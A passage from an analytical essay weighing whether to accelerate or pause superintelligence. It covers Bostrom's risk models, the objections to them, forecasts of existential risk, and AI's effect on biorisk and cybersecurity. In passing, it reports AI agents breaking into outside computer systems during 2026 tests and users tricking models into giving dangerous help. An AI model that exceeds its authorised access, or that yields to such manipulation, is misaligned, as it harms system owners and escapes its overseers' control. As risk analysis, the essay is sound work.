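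The last row allows for people who value ten extra years more in a short life than in a very long one. Few people, for example, would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. People with this preference wait longer to launch, but they still accept large risks, launching when the danger is about 18%, 21% and 58% in the three cases.

Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its danger could be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at first. Each time research cuts the danger by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current danger. The test is weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass it 80% of the time. It is still useful if developers act on the results, launching sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario,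 testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cuts the average danger at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the danger.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to advance quickly just after the final AI system is built, then slow down. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems. Afterwards, they can examine the final system directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. In one set of scenarios, research reduces the danger at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

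At those rates, a danger of 50% falls to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20% over the next five. If the system already exists, the best pause is 1.3 years. It is less than four months if the danger starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

If people can also choose when the system arrives, it is often best to hurry. Suppose the system is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the danger today is 50%. The best plan is to get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date by much, and thinks small changes to the pause probably matter more.

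The plan fails if the pause never happens. In the same example, people who hurry and then launch without stopping face a 50% risk, whereas ten more years of ordinary research would have cut it to 30%. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. His plan also calls for pausing when a launch would be most profitable. The size of the burst is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast safety research would go with such a system to study.

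### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include the overhang, the flight of research to other countries and the heavy enforcement that Belrose had warned of in 2023. He adds that research may move into secret military projects, and that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.

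Bostrom thinks a government moratorium carries more of these risks than a pause by the leading developer. A worldwide ban could prevent the shift into military projects, but it would be more likely to become permanent because no country could continue the work. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors.

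One LessWrong commenter objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This is a fair answer to the overhang argument, but it does not help a government that has to decide whether to attempt a pause before knowing whether it will succeed. That government would also need to know how likely each failure is, and Bostrom gives no estimates.

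### The old, the poor and the young

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a 50% danger and 10% progress, someone who expects to live eight more years should want to launch at once, while someone who expects to live sixty should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward. Bostrom thinks there is a case for doing this.

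Bostrom considers an opposing view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On this view, a launch would offer the old little and could deprive the young of the years they were due, so it should come much later. He rejects this because people mostly dislike the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

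Many people would consider others as well as themselves when choosing a date. Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall, because grandparents who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

### People who do not exist yet

That balance covers only people who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, pointed out that the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. Oliver Habryka went further, comparing the paper's person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. This is consistent with the calculation if the hopes were not too slim. By that reasoning, a generation with 40 years to lose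 and 1,400 to gain should accept any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a sensible moral outlook and so was worth studying separately. He also argued that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people in future millennia, and that his earlier papers on the far future were even further from how governments decide. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. He was confident that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

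Habryka's distinction matters because a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. The commenter who found the misprint also calculated how long people should wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% danger and 10% progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the danger at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case in the basic table, they would wait at least four years.

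Some commenters wanted more weight on the living. One argued that a pause could gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that counting vast numbers of possible people makes everyone alive now count for almost nothing. This commenter cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about the living, along with a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. The commenter admitted, however, that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low, so the argument does not support acceleration at the high risks in Bostrom's tables. Another commenter, who denied that person-affecting views are selfish, put the chance of an AI disaster well above 50% and noted that Bostrom's own models often favour a pause of several years.

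### Consent and what people want

Jan Kulveit, the first critic in the LessWrong discussion, objected that people also want things that measures of length and quality of life leave out. They may want their children to be happy or the world to continue, or they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's own wishes.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He suggested that AI could make the world easier to understand, and said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate study of existential risk. He added that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He also expected that the processes deciding AI's future would probably be neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

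Häggström thought that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that telling them they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence, but he did not demand unanimous consent, since that would amount to a ban. He complained that Bostrom wrote nothing about consent.

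This objection does not depend on the numbers used in the models. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused. Bostrom's results show that the young and the old have reason to disagree about the launch date. But a vote might not produce the date that is best for existing people on average, because voters could keep postponing the launch, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*.

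### Who would get the extra years

Other commenters doubted that success would give everyone a longer life, because the rich might keep the treatments for themselves or some countries might go without. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. But if one person in ten received the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the basic limit would still be 77%. Using an average is a weakness here, because nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

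One commenter feared that powerful people might align an AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death for some people. The worst outcome in Bostrom's models is that everyone dies, so allowing for servitude would lower the risk worth taking. Bostrom instead notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He writes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, and plausibly as high as 100%. A 100% chance would be tolerable only if the survivors could expect lives at least as long and as good as they would have had anyway.

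Bostrom shows that the best pause would be longer if people could live longer without superintelligence. In the scenario where the system already exists and its danger is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medicine has already cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it grows to almost 15 years. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety research in detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He added that freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them may already work, though hardly anyone signs up for it. If weaker AI can deliver much of the medicine, people can have many of the extra years without the risk of building superintelligence.

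### The life of a number

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as general support for acceleration, then fall back on the narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom thought this plausible and said he was not particularly good at staying on message. He wrote in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

However, some of Bostrom's wording makes the misreading easy. The table that contains the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and he wrote in the abstract that high chances of catastrophe "are often worth accepting". In the version on his website, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he wrote only that this "becomes plausible". The abstract also reached readers separately from the models when the economics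 blog Marginal Revolution reposted it in February 2026.

To make the 97% figure easier to judge, another commenter compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan in which 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, yet almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are reasons to dislike the second plan more, but they do not make the first one attractive.

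Häggström wrote that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares. He especially worried that it would encourage Dario Amodei, whose January essay he also criticised. By September, Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down.

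## How large the other dangers are and whether AI lowers them

Unlike Bostrom's 2026 argument, the original case for speeding up AI depends on premises 1 and 2, which concern how large the other dangers are and whether AI can end them.

The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They did so for two scenarios. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. In the slow one, it is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, the median estimates were a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause and a 10% chance of one from AI. With slow progress, the median estimate for one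 from AI was 2%, and AI accounted for about 30% of the total risk.

These answers allow a rough test of whether the experts expected AI to remove other dangers. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves about 5 percentage points for other dangers. In the slow scenario, the total works out to between 6% and 7%, and the remainder is again about 5 points. The comparison is imprecise because medians don't subtract neatly and some of the experts thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe. But if they had expected very capable AI to end the other dangers, the remainder should have been clearly smaller in the rapid scenario.

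Someone who favours speed could reply that the forecasts stop in 2100, but the protection would continue after that. Five percentage points of risk by 2100 is about 0.07% a year. If rapid progress adds 8 percentage points of AI risk and then permanently removes the 0.07% yearly risk, humanity is better off after about 120 years. It would be better off sooner if a slower world had to face AI risk later anyway.

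Smaller disasters are much more likely. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They gave 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. They started their pandemic estimate from a count of four in the past century, including Covid and HIV. None of the four came close to ending humanity, so a high chance of another pandemic is a poor guide to existential risk.

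### Ord's estimates and the tournament

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. He counts extinction and also any collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. He warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

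| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9% | 1% |

The experts were more worried. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, and a reader of the announcement noted that the experts' figure for nuclear war was 0.55%.

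Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, but Ord's figure for engineered disease is 330 times theirs. This difference affects premise 2 as well as premise 1, because better medicine would remove a large part of the danger Ord describes but do little about nuclear war, which worried the superforecasters more than engineered disease did.

In both sets of estimates, most of the risk from sources other than AI has no clearly identified cause. Ord gives 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 to a group of "other" ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists that group as dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The two categories make up well over half of his non-AI risk. The superforecasters gave about 0.6% to extinction from causes other than AI, but their figures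 for disease, nuclear war and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%. A superintelligence might be the best protection against a danger nobody has thought of, but it might also create one, and it could make a lasting dystopia easier to run.

The named dangers have also changed without superintelligence, and ordinary policy can evidently raise or lower them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the field of nuclear arms reduction had lost its largest funder. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because countries were emitting less than the worst projections assumed and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming.

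### What became of the nanotechnological war

Nobody has built the self-copying weapons that Yudkowsky expected before 2015, so the war did not happen. But experts took the danger seriously for years after he stopped citing it as a reason to hurry. Michael Aird's 2020 database includes the median answers from the 2008 conference survey that Beckstead used. The median estimate was a 5% chance that nanotechnological weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI and more than twice the figure for an engineered pandemic. The estimate for a nanotechnological accident was 0.5%. Together, the two nanotechnology risks make up nearly 40% of the 14 percentage points that Beckstead assigned to dangers other than AI.

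By 2020, nanotechnology was one of the five items in Ord's "other" group. Samotsvety's main table in 2024 included alien invasion but not nanotechnology. AI was supposed to protect humanity from nanotechnology, but in the 2022 tournament nanobots came up as one of the ways an AI might kill people.

This is strong evidence against the early dates, but weaker evidence that the machines are impossible. AI that speeds up research in chemistry and engineering could still bring them closer. But a danger that can't arrive without advanced AI is not a reason to develop it faster.

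### What a year's delay has to achieve

Ord's figures imply a 5/6 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe over the next century and a 9/10 chance of avoiding one from AI. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of about 92.6% of surviving everything else, which corresponds to a background hazard h of about 0.077% a year. If the danger p of launching superintelligence is 10%, the threshold h(1 − p) is 0.07 percentage points, so a year of research has to lower the danger from 10% to about 9.93% to break even.

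The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, keeping p at 10%. The last column shows the longest delay that could be worthwhile even if the delay made AI perfectly safe.

| Source of the estimate | Background hazard per year | Required yearly fall in AI danger | Longest worthwhile delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.007 points | 1,300 years |
| Tournament experts | 0.04% | 0.04 points | 260 years |
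| Ord, 2020 | 0.08% | 0.07 points | 135 years |
| 2008 conference | 0.16% | 0.15 points | 65 years |
| Scott Alexander, 2023 | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 15 years |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 5.7% | 5.1 points | Under 2 years |

If Ord's estimate of the hazard is three times too low, the required fall in AI risk rises to about 0.2 percentage points. In 2022 McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would lower that risk by one percentage point. If that guess is roughly right, waiting at least a year is better under every estimate in the table except Yudkowsky's.

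The tournament's extinction figures may be too low here, because they leave out a collapse that people survive but never recover from. If every catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity led to such a collapse, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk would rise to about 0.09% a year and the experts' to about 0.12%. Even on this very pessimistic assumption, a year's delay would have to lower a 10% danger from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points to break even.

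Using the same p for everyone ignores the fact that participants who thought AI more dangerous also tended to give higher figures for disease and nuclear war. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and the experts put it at 6%. With these figures as p, a year of research has to remove about 0.8% of the existing danger based on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.6% based on the experts'. Ord's estimates give 0.7%. The three sources give very different estimates of how much danger humanity is in, but these imply nearly the same minimum pace for safety research.

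The danger also varies from decade to decade. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's pandemic forecasts into yearly rates. For an engineered disease that kills more than 1% of humanity, the experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that. A year of waiting in the 2040s would therefore carry about seven times as much of this risk as a year in the 2060s. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so this pattern is uncertain, but it suggests that they expected the danger to fall after 2050, whether through AI or other better defences.

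### How far to trust the forecasts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament left both sides' views almost unchanged. The experts may have been unusual, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But people who did well on the short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk, so the results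 so far give little reason to trust either group more on extinction.

The wording of a question can change the answer. When the institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Experts also disagree widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. James Fodor, whose figures are in Aird's database, responded to Ord by putting the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics over a century at 0.0002%. Ord's figure, which was for existential catastrophe, was about 16,000 times higher. Fodor said that his numbers should not be taken very seriously.

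*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. That is a good reason not to treat 0.07 points as a measurement. But a government that hurries or delays AI still acts on some view of these risks, even if it never puts numbers on them. People who want to hurry AI because of other dangers especially need the background hazard to be high, and few published estimates put it that high.

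### AI and engineered disease

The best evidence on how AI affects another danger comes from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, deliberately or by accident, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

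The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. Passing the test does not show that AI can help an amateur succeed in a laboratory, but the experts had said in advance that this result would indicate much greater danger.

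They also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The yearly risk was then 1.25%, but safeguards lowered it to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most capable models (the numbers that make up a model) private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. The law would have to require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. These safeguards would be hard to apply to AI models whose weights are already public, because anyone can copy those models and strip out their protections.

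*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result using past cases as well as expert judgement. It covers only attackers acting alone. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean an average of 12,000 more deaths a year.

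These increases are serious, but the resulting increase in existential risk is much smaller. If one in 100 of the epidemics in the institute's study would end civilisation for good, raising their yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 0.012 percentage points to the background hazard, taking Ord's figure from 0.077% to 0.089%. One in 100 is probably too high, because the superforecasters expected extinction in only about one in 80 engineered-disease catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller. AI would raise the hazard much more if it helped someone design a disease far worse than any in nature.

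AI can help defenders too. Ord noted that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold had since predicted 200 million. Knowing these structures helps researchers design vaccines and drugs, but he warned that faster biology could also create new dangers before people are ready for them. He was most enthusiastic about two other technologies. One reads all the genetic material in a sample, perhaps from a city's waste water, and can reveal a new germ before anybody feels ill. The other cleans indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. Both work against natural and engineered germs and are of little use to an attacker.

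Most of the work of defending against pandemics does not require superintelligence. Before Covid, new vaccines usually took many years to develop, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Yet Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for the next pandemic. Where the obstacle is money or political will, a more intelligent AI may not help much.

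### AI and computer security

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey took this as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. That year, AI agents from several companies also broke into outside computer systems during tests.

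Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This gave defenders only a short head start in using the new ability, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, though with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Mathematical proof may offer a more lasting advantage. AI can now write machine-checkable proofs that a piece of software has certain security properties, work that used to take experts years. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, however clever the attacker, whereas a patch removes only a flaw that somebody has found. But a proof covers only the properties it was written to establish, so a program proven never to crash can still reveal a password to anyone who asks for it.

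The 2026 expert panel expected attackers to gain more than defenders, at least for the next few years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panel members expected fraud to drive the increase, through faked voices, faked videos and messages tailored to each victim. Proofs about software don't prevent this kind of fraud, because it works by deceiving people.

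Cybercrime on this scale does not threaten human survival. Computer security affects existential risk mainly because attackers might gain access to targets such as power grids, biological laboratories or nuclear command systems. It also affects the danger from AI itself, because someone who steals a powerful model may run it without safeguards.

### On the way to superintelligence and after it

All this evidence concerns AI systems that exist or may exist soon, but the case for speed depends on a finished superintelligence. Weaker AI could raise the background hazard and a superintelligence could still end it. People would then have a reason to get through the dangerous stage quickly.

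If weaker AI adds an amount *a* to the background hazard *h*, the break-even rule requires a year's delay at that stage to lower *p* by more than (*h* + *a*)(1 − *p*). If *a* equals Ord's estimate of *h* and *p* is 10%, the required fall doubles from 0.07 to 0.14 percentage points. But if safeguards remove nine-tenths of *a*, as the experts expected for one biological scenario, the required fall is less than 0.08 points. Safeguards on weaker AI are an alternative to rushing past it, and people can adopt them without first solving alignment. A delay that begins before the dangerous abilities arrive avoids the added hazard altogether, though it is too late to do this for some abilities.

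No experiment can yet show what a friendly superintelligence would do about the other dangers. The closest substitute is the panel's rapid scenario, in which experts expected large health benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow, and an American life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 instead of 85. This supports the hope that AI will save many lives, but the benefit is far smaller than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation implies. If a successful launch added only ten years to the 40 that people have left on average, the highest worthwhile risk under his simplest formula would be 20% instead of 97%.

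The same experts were less hopeful about politics. They gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. One Samotsvety forecaster thought superintelligence had about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it did, the forecaster guessed, the resulting instability might raise the chance of a war that killed more than a million people in a year from about 25% to about 60%. This is one person's rough guess, but it concerns the period that advocates of speed most often leave out, when governments can see a superintelligence coming but it cannot yet protect anyone.
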